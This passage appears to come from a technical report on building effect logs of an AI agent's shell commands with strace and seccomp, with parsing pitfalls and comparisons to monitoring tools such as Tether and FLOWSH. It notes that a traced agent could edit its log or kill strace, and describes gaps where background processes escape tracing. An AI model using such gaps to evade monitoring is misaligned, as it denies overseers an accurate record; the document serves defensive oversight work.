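Since Linux 5.0, a filter can return `SECCOMP_RET_USER_NOTIF` instead of `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE`. The kernel then pauses the call and notifies another process, the supervisor, through a file descriptor. The supervisor can supply a result or, since Linux 5.5, tell the kernel to run the call normally.

Rossi and colleagues measured less than half as much overhead per call with this method as with ptrace. It also leaves ptrace free, so a supervised command can still run gdb, LeakSanitizer or its own strace.

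The main drawback for an effect log is that the supervisor doesn't receive the return value of a call it lets continue. The log would show that a test called `unlink` on `test.db`, but not whether the file existed. To get the return value, the supervisor has to make the call itself and pass the result back, which requires reproducing the process's current directory, permissions and view of the file system. The supervisor also gets no events for forks, execs and exits, so it has to build the process tree some other way.

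According to the Linux manual pages, a thread can have only one seccomp filter that uses user notification. If a container or sandbox has already installed one, adding a second fails with `EBUSY`. If the supervisor dies, the chosen calls fail with `ENOSYS`, as they do when a process loses its tracer.

### rr's in-process buffering

rr, the record-and-replay debugger, avoids most stops even for calls that it records. It preloads a library into each process and rewrites common system call instructions so that they jump into the library. The library makes the call, stores the result in a buffer that rr can read later, and returns to the program without waiting for rr.

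A seccomp filter makes this possible because it receives the address of the calling instruction, and the library makes its calls from a known address. rr's filter allows calls from that address and returns `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` for others, so any call that the library doesn't handle still stops under ptrace. A static binary doesn't load the library, so rr records it through ordinary ptrace stops.

Because rr rewrites the instructions, it can also buffer calls that bypass the C library's public functions. A simple preloaded library such as LaForge's would miss those calls. The saving from buffering depends on how many of a command's calls the library can handle and how much other work the tracer does.

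For an effect log, buffering helps most with calls that are too frequent to stop at but still belong in the log, such as `write`. A filter can only stop at each of these calls, with the full delay, or leave them out. But rewriting a program's instructions while it runs is far more complicated than installing a ten-line filter, and a malicious program could alter a buffer in its own memory. rr would be a poor choice for routine builds because it runs all of a command's threads and processes on one core at a time, so a parallel build would lose its speedup.

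## Producing an effect log for each agent command

strace records a chosen set of system calls while each command runs, and a small program then reduces the trace to an effect log of the changes a reviewer needs to see.

### The wrapper command

This script suits an agent that starts a new shell for each command. `COMMAND` contains the agent's command, and `LOG` is the path of a new file. Naming the file after the tool call's ID makes the log easy to match with the transcript.

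```
C=open,openat,openat2,creat,truncate         # open, create, empty
C=$C,mkdir,mkdirat,mknod,mknodat             # create other objects
C=$C,rename,renameat,renameat2               # rename or replace
C=$C,unlink,unlinkat,rmdir                   # delete
C=$C,link,linkat,symlink,symlinkat           # link
C=$C,chmod,fchmod,fchmodat,?fchmodat2        # permissions
C=$C,chown,lchown,fchown,fchownat            # ownership
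C=$C,execve,execveat                         # start a program
C=$C,connect,bind                            # network
C=$C,fork,vfork,clone,clone3,chdir,fchdir    # needed for parsing
C=$C,?io_uring_setup                         # warns of missing effects

strace -f --seccomp-bpf -y -ttt -s 1000 -o "$LOG" \
    -e trace="$C" bash -c "$COMMAND"
```

strace exits with the command's own exit status, so the agent normally gets the same result as without the wrapper. Commands that use `sudo` are the main exception, because a setuid program doesn't gain root privileges under this filter.

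| Option | Why the wrapper uses it |
|---|---|
| `-f` | Follows every program the shell starts. `--seccomp-bpf` has no effect without it. |
| `--seccomp-bpf` | Limits the stops to the listed calls. |
| `-y` | Prints the path beside each descriptor, and the current directory beside `AT_FDCWD`. |
| `-ttt` | Starts each line with the time in seconds since 1970, to the microsecond. |
| `-s 1000` | Keeps long program arguments from being cut off. |
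| `-o` | Keeps the trace out of the error output that the agent reads. |

With `-ff`, strace writes one log file per process instead of a single file. This avoids most `<unfinished ...>` lines, and the separate program `strace-log-merge` can combine the files afterwards. But a build may start thousands of processes, and one file is usually easier to manage than thousands. If the argument to `-o` begins with `|`, strace pipes the trace to another program, which can discard unwanted lines before they reach the disk. This doesn't work with `-ff`.

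The wrapper leaves out `-v`, which would print every program's environment variables in full. These often include passwords and access tokens.

The command runs as the same user as strace, so it could edit the log or kill strace. If the agent may be trying to hide something, an administrator can run strace as root, use `-u` to run the command as a non-root user, and keep the logs in a directory that only root can open.

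### Choosing the calls

Many effects have an older and a newer system call, and programs use both. The attack signatures of the monitoring tools Falco and Tracee refer to `openat2`, `renameat2` and `execveat` as well as the older calls, according to Houssel and colleagues. They also refer to `open_by_handle_at`, which opens a file without a path. This call normally requires a privilege that agent commands lack, so the wrapper omits it.

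The system call names in the script are for x86-64. A 64-bit ARM kernel has no `open` or `rename`, and an older strace may not recognise `fchmodat2`. A question mark before a name makes strace ignore the name if no such call exists.

The list includes `fchmod` and `fchown` because a program can use them on a file that it opened only for reading. It leaves out `ftruncate`, `copy_file_range` and `write` because they need a descriptor open for writing, and the log already contains the `openat` that produced that descriptor, provided the file was opened during the trace. The same applies to writes through a shared memory mapping.

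The log also misses some smaller effects. `utimensat` changes a file's timestamps, which `make` uses to decide what to rebuild, and `setxattr` changes its extended attributes. Both are easy to add. Programs can also send UDP messages with `sendto` without first calling `connect`. Tracing `sendto` and `sendmsg` would catch these messages, but it would also stop the process for ordinary socket traffic.

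### Logging opens instead of writes

A program usually opens a file once but may write to it thousands of times. Suppose a test suite writes 200,000 lines to `test.log`, one call per line. At 12 microseconds per stopped call, logging every `write` would add 2.4 seconds, while logging the single `openat` would add 12 microseconds. A filter on `write` would also stop the program at every `write` to a terminal, pipe or socket, because strace's filter selects calls by number alone.

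An open for writing shows that a program could have changed a file, but not that it did. Some programs open a file for reading and writing but only read it, or open it just to lock it. The log also doesn't show how much a program wrote or when.

The log can also name the wrong program. In the running example, the shell opens `test.log` and `run_tests` writes to it, so the log names the shell. If the agent opened a file and passed it to the command as standard output, the log contains no open for that file.

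Comparing the files before and after the command solves the first of these problems. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell for AI agents that does this with OverlayFS, a Linux file system that puts a writable layer on top of existing directories. A command's changes go into that layer and leave the original files untouched. After the command finishes, FLOWSH examines the layer to find the files that the command created, modified or deleted, so it doesn't count every open for writing as a change.

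A simpler check is to list files with their sizes and modification times before and after the command, then compare the lists. Comparing hashes also catches changes that leave the size and modification time the same. Either method finds the changed files but not the program that changed them, so it complements the trace.

### The running example

This is an illustrative log of `sed -i s/8080/9090/ config.toml && make test`, with most lines left out. The project is in `/app`, and three dots replace the environment and a few other arguments.

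```
4100 1796464801.102311 execve("/usr/bin/bash", ["bash", "-c", "sed -i s/8080/9090/ config.toml && make test"], ...) = 0
4101 1796464801.106027 execve("/usr/bin/sed", ["sed", "-i", "s/8080/9090/", "config.toml"], ...) = 0
4101 1796464801.107204 openat(AT_FDCWD</app>, "config.toml", O_RDONLY) = 3</app/config.toml>
4101 1796464801.107391 openat(AT_FDCWD</app>, "./sedQ7mZkP", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0600) = 4</app/sedQ7mZkP>
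4101 1796464801.107655 rename("./sedQ7mZkP", "config.toml") = 0
4102 1796464801.109480 execve("/usr/bin/make", ["make", "test"], ...) = 0
4102 1796464801.113902 clone3({flags=CLONE_VM|CLONE_VFORK, ...}, 88 <unfinished ...>
4103 1796464801.114377 execve("/usr/bin/gcc", ["gcc", "-o", "run_tests", "tests.c"], ...) = 0
4102 1796464801.114691 <... clone3 resumed>) = 4103
4107 1796464801.188015 execve("/usr/bin/ld", ["ld", "-o", "run_tests", ...], ...) = 0
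4107 1796464801.190266 openat(AT_FDCWD</app>, "run_tests", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 5</app/run_tests>
4107 1796464801.201754 chmod("run_tests", 0755) = 0
4108 1796464801.207718 execve("/bin/sh", ["/bin/sh", "-c", "./run_tests > test.log"], ...) = 0
4108 1796464801.208845 openat(AT_FDCWD</app>, "test.log", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 3</app/test.log>
4108 1796464801.209310 execve("./run_tests", ["./run_tests"], ...) = 0
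4108 1796464801.210122 unlink("test.db") = -1 ENOENT (No such file or directory)
4108 1796464801.211540 connect(3<socket:[51877]>, {sa_family=AF_INET, sin_port=htons(9090), ...}, 16) = -1 ECONNREFUSED (Connection refused)
```

A reviewer needs only this much of it:

| Process | Program | Action | Path or address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | sed | Replaced | `/app/config.toml` |
| 4107 | ld | Created or overwrote, then made executable | `/app/run_tests` |
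| 4108 | sh | Created or overwrote | `/app/test.log` |
| 4108 | run_tests | Tried to delete, but the file did not exist | `/app/test.db` |
| 4108 | run_tests | Tried to connect, but nothing was listening | port 9090 |

The reducing program gets from the log to the table like this:

1. It joins each unfinished line to the line that resumes it.
2. It labels each call with the last program that its process successfully started.
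3. It drops files opened only for reading, unless they are on a watch list that includes names such as `.env`.
4. It turns every path into an absolute one.
5. It combines related calls. sed created a temporary file and renamed it over `config.toml`, which makes one replacement. A file that the command both created and deleted, such as gcc's temporary assembly code, needs no row.

The table uses "Created or overwrote" because these `openat` calls don't show whether the file already existed. A list of the files that existed beforehand distinguishes the two cases.

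Step 3 doesn't change tracing time, because strace has already stopped the process at each read-only open. It mainly makes the log readable, since a compiler may open hundreds of header files for each source file, and every dynamically linked program opens its libraries.

### Parsing traps

#### Calls split across two lines

In the log above, make's `clone3` starts on one line and finishes two lines later. A parser that expects a result on each line would miss the return value, 4103. Since a thread can be in only one system call at a time, its ID is enough to match the halves:

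```
for each line:
    tid, time, text = split(line)
    if text ends with "<unfinished ...>":
        started[tid] = time, text without the marker
    else if text begins with "<... ":
        begun, first_half = started.pop(tid)
        handle(tid, begun, first_half + text after "resumed>")
    else:
        handle(tid, time, text)
```

When a thread other than the leader calls exec, however, the parser has to use strace's `superseded by execve` message to move the saved half of the call to the thread's new ID. Any call still in `started` when the trace ends has no recorded result.

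#### Relative paths

`openat` and the other `*at` calls take a directory descriptor, and `-y` prints that directory's path. Older calls such as `rename`, `unlink` and `chmod` take only a path, so `rename("./sedQ7mZkP", "config.toml")` in the example doesn't show which `config.toml` sed replaced.

The parser therefore has to track each process's current directory, so the list includes `chdir`, `fchdir` and the calls that create processes. The wrapper provides the first shell's starting directory.

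For a successful open, the parser should use the path that `-y` prints after the return value, because strace looks up that path after the kernel has opened the file.

#### Failed calls that succeed later

A parser should usually drop failed calls from the list of changes, but it should keep `connect` calls that fail with `EINPROGRESS`. Many programs, including those written in Go or for Node.js, use non-blocking sockets, where `connect` returns this error immediately while the connection continues in the background and often succeeds. Dropping these calls would remove most of such a program's network activity from the effect log. The log should list them as connections that the program started, with an unknown outcome.

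`connect` also shows an IP address but no host name. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a security monitor for agents that runs on strace and recovers the host names by combining the trace with a network proxy's records.

#### The order of lines under --successful-only

The `-z` option, or `--successful-only`, removes failed calls, but it would remove the `EINPROGRESS` connections too. It also lists calls in the order they finished. In an example in *strace(1)*, a `clock_gettime` appears above a `select` that another thread began half a second earlier. Sorting by timestamp restores the order calls began. Recording everything and dropping the failures afterwards is simpler.

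#### Truncated strings and escaped names

By default, strace cuts strings off at 32 bytes, so the command in the first line of the example would appear as `"sed -i s/8080/9090/ config.toml "...`, without `&& make test`. The limit doesn't apply to file names, so paths in the log are always complete. Among the calls in the wrapper's list, the limit mainly affects program arguments, and raising it to 1,000 bytes makes the log only slightly longer.

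strace prints non-ASCII characters as octal codes, so `café.txt` becomes `caf\303\251.txt`. It also escapes quotation marks and line breaks in file names. A parser has to decode these, and it shouldn't search a line for text such as `= 0` without first skipping the quoted strings, since a file name can contain that text. `-xx` prints all strings in hexadecimal, which is harder for people to read but easier to parse correctly.

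### Where one command ends and the next begins

If the agent lets the user choose the shell program, the user can substitute a script that runs the real shell under strace. Each log covers one command if the agent starts a new shell for each command.

Other agents keep one shell open and send it commands one at a time, so that `cd` and `export` carry over to later commands. The wrapper can't enclose a single command in such a shell. Attaching strace with `-p` before each command and detaching it afterwards gives each command its own log, but the seccomp filter doesn't work with `-p`.

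The open shell can also run each command through the wrapper, in a new `bash -c`, which produces separate, filtered logs. But a `cd` or `export` affects only the inner shell, so the agent has to save the directory and variables after each command and restore them before the next.

The remaining option is to start the long-lived shell itself under the wrapper and split its single log by command afterwards. Timestamps from the agent's transcript give rough boundaries between commands, but more exact ones require markers in the log.

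*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) uses signals to mark where recording starts and stops. Its tool looks for malicious machine-learning models by tracing what happens when a program loads or runs one. The traced process sends itself SIGUSR1 just before loading or running the model and SIGUSR2 just after, and the tracer records system calls only between the two signals. strace prints signals by default, so a shell could mark its commands in the same way. The shell would first have to run `trap : USR1 USR2`, because these signals normally end a process.

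A signal doesn't identify the command, though. A failed attempt to open a made-up path can include the tool call's ID:

```
{ true < /effect-log/17/start; } 2>/dev/null
```

bash makes the attempt itself, without starting another process, and the log then contains an `openat` of `/effect-log/17/start` that failed with `ENOENT`. The agent can send a similar line with `end` after it has saved the command's exit status. The reducing program should ignore `/dev/null`, which this line also opens.

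Markers show when a command began and ended, but a process from command 16 may still be running when command 17 starts. The parser should use the process tree to assign each change to a command. If the shell created a process between the markers for command 16, any changes made by that process or its descendants belong to command 16, no matter when they happen.

### Commands that leave a process running

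Suppose an agent runs `npm run dev > dev.log 2>&1 &` to start a development server. Without tracing, the shell starts the server in the background and exits, and the agent can continue. Under the wrapper, strace waits until the server exits, so the agent's tool call appears to hang.

If the agent then reaches its time limit and kills strace, `--kill-on-exit` ends the server too, and the agent may go on to test a server that no longer exists. These are the main ways to deal with the problem:

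| Method | Does the agent continue at once? | Does the server survive? | Are its later effects logged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add `-D` to the wrapper | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the same log |
| Give each server its own wrapper and log | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate log |
| Omit `--seccomp-bpf` and interrupt strace when the shell exits | Yes | Usually | No |
| Kill all remaining processes when the shell exits | Yes | No | There are none |

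The smallest change is to add `-D`, which makes the shell a direct child of the agent. The agent can then continue when the shell exits, while strace keeps tracing the server. *strace(1)* doesn't list `-D` as incompatible with the filter. strace must still run for as long as the server does.

With `-D`, the agent continues before the log is finished. The reducing program can treat the shell's own exit line, such as `4100 ... +++ exited with 0 +++`, as the end of the foreground command and report anything later as a background effect. An agent that waits for the command's output pipes to close may still hang, because the server or strace itself can keep a pipe open.

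If the agent has a distinct way of starting background commands, a separate wrapper for each server keeps the server's effects apart from those of the command that started it. This doesn't help with servers that start as a side effect, such as a build daemon, so `-D` is still useful as a default.

Interrupting strace leaves the server running untraced. This method also needs `-I 2`, which lets a signal interrupt strace while it waits, and the foreground command doesn't benefit from the filter. Sistla and colleagues accept the same gap in coverage, but Tether pauses any process that outlives its command, then resumes or ends it according to the security policy. Tracing has stopped by then, so a policy can instead forbid such processes entirely.

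Killing all of a command's processes when the command ends, as FLOWSH does, gives the most complete log, but it prevents work that needs a background process such as a server or a virtual machine. Kim and colleagues found that this caused 21 failures in one set of 267 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

`docker build` also hands its work to a daemon that strace doesn't follow. *straceprof*, a tool that draws a timeline of a build from an strace log, recommends `podman build` instead. Podman builds without a daemon, so strace can follow the processes it starts. But when an ordinary user runs Podman, it relies on setuid helper programs, so it may fail under the wrapper unless root runs both.

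### Research tools that trace shell commands

*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) is the system closest to this wrapper, and it predates the agent tools. It aims to automatically describe what a shell command does. Programs that speed up shell scripts or find bugs in them already used such descriptions, but people had to write each one by hand.

Caruca works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the command's manual page and lists its options and the type of each argument.
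2. Caruca generates many ways of running the command, with up to four options each. It also varies the files, so that a path may lead to a file, a directory or nothing.
3. It runs each variant under strace in a fresh OverlayFS layer. strace records a narrow set of calls that involve files, with a seccomp filter to avoid the other stops.
4. It classifies each recorded call as a read or a write, compares the layer with the original files, and derives a general description.

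If `path` refers to an ordinary file, the simplified trace of `rm path` contains only a read and a deletion of that path. The language model is not involved in observing the command.

The descriptions were correct for 59 of 60 commands that already had handwritten ones. The exception was `git`, because Caruca's test files didn't include a repository. `rm` alone has 8,749,056 variants, but 80 of 120 commands took less than an hour on a machine that ran variants in parallel. Those times include everything Caruca does, so they don't show how much time strace added.

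Caruca's results support combining a short list of system calls with a comparison of files, but they can't replace a log of the agent's own command. A description of `make` doesn't show what a particular Makefile will run, and Caruca doesn't test the effect of environment variables.

Tether, from Google DeepMind, runs each command an agent proposes under strace in an OverlayFS layer, while a proxy holds back network requests. It then translates the trace into 11 kinds of action, such as `create`, `copy` and `delete`, and checks the actions against a security policy. If the policy allows them, Tether copies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the changes.

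Two of Tether's choices are useful for any effect log. For each change, it records both the program that made the system call and the program that started it. It also groups unmodified system directories under a single name, because a listing such as `ls -la /` would otherwise produce hundreds of entries.

Tether also has to infer where data went, because a system call trace can't show this exactly. If a process reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, Tether assumes that data from `a.txt` may have ended up in `b.txt`. This makes some harmless commands look suspicious. A recursive `grep` opens every file it searches, including secret ones, and such reads caused 17 of the 74 false alarms in the evaluation. An effect log that only lists changes doesn't need this assumption.

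Sistla and colleagues write that strace's overhead slowed their experiments but give no figure. They suggest replacing it with an eBPF-based tracer for larger deployments. There appears to be no published measurement of strace or ptrace overhead on an agent's shell commands.

A shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds in FLOWSH and 61 to 78 milliseconds in a permissive sandbox. FLOWSH watches file accesses with eBPF rather than ptrace, so these times don't measure the cost of producing an effect log with ptrace. Most of the extra time went on processing the eBPF records and looking up security labels, which includes starting another process in the sandbox. FLOWSH attaches these labels to files, but an effect log doesn't need them.

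eBPF monitoring can cost far less than that. *Agent-Warden* (2026), another eBPF tool for agents, added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time of a test that repeatedly started processes, read and wrote files, and renamed them.

The tool by Digregorio and colleagues uses ptrace, and its tracing added between 0.001 and 3.2 seconds to loading or running a model. The overhead was greater when loading larger models, because reading their files takes more system calls. Digregorio and colleagues consider this acceptable for scanning models in advance, but recommend a method with lower overhead than ptrace for monitoring them in live use.
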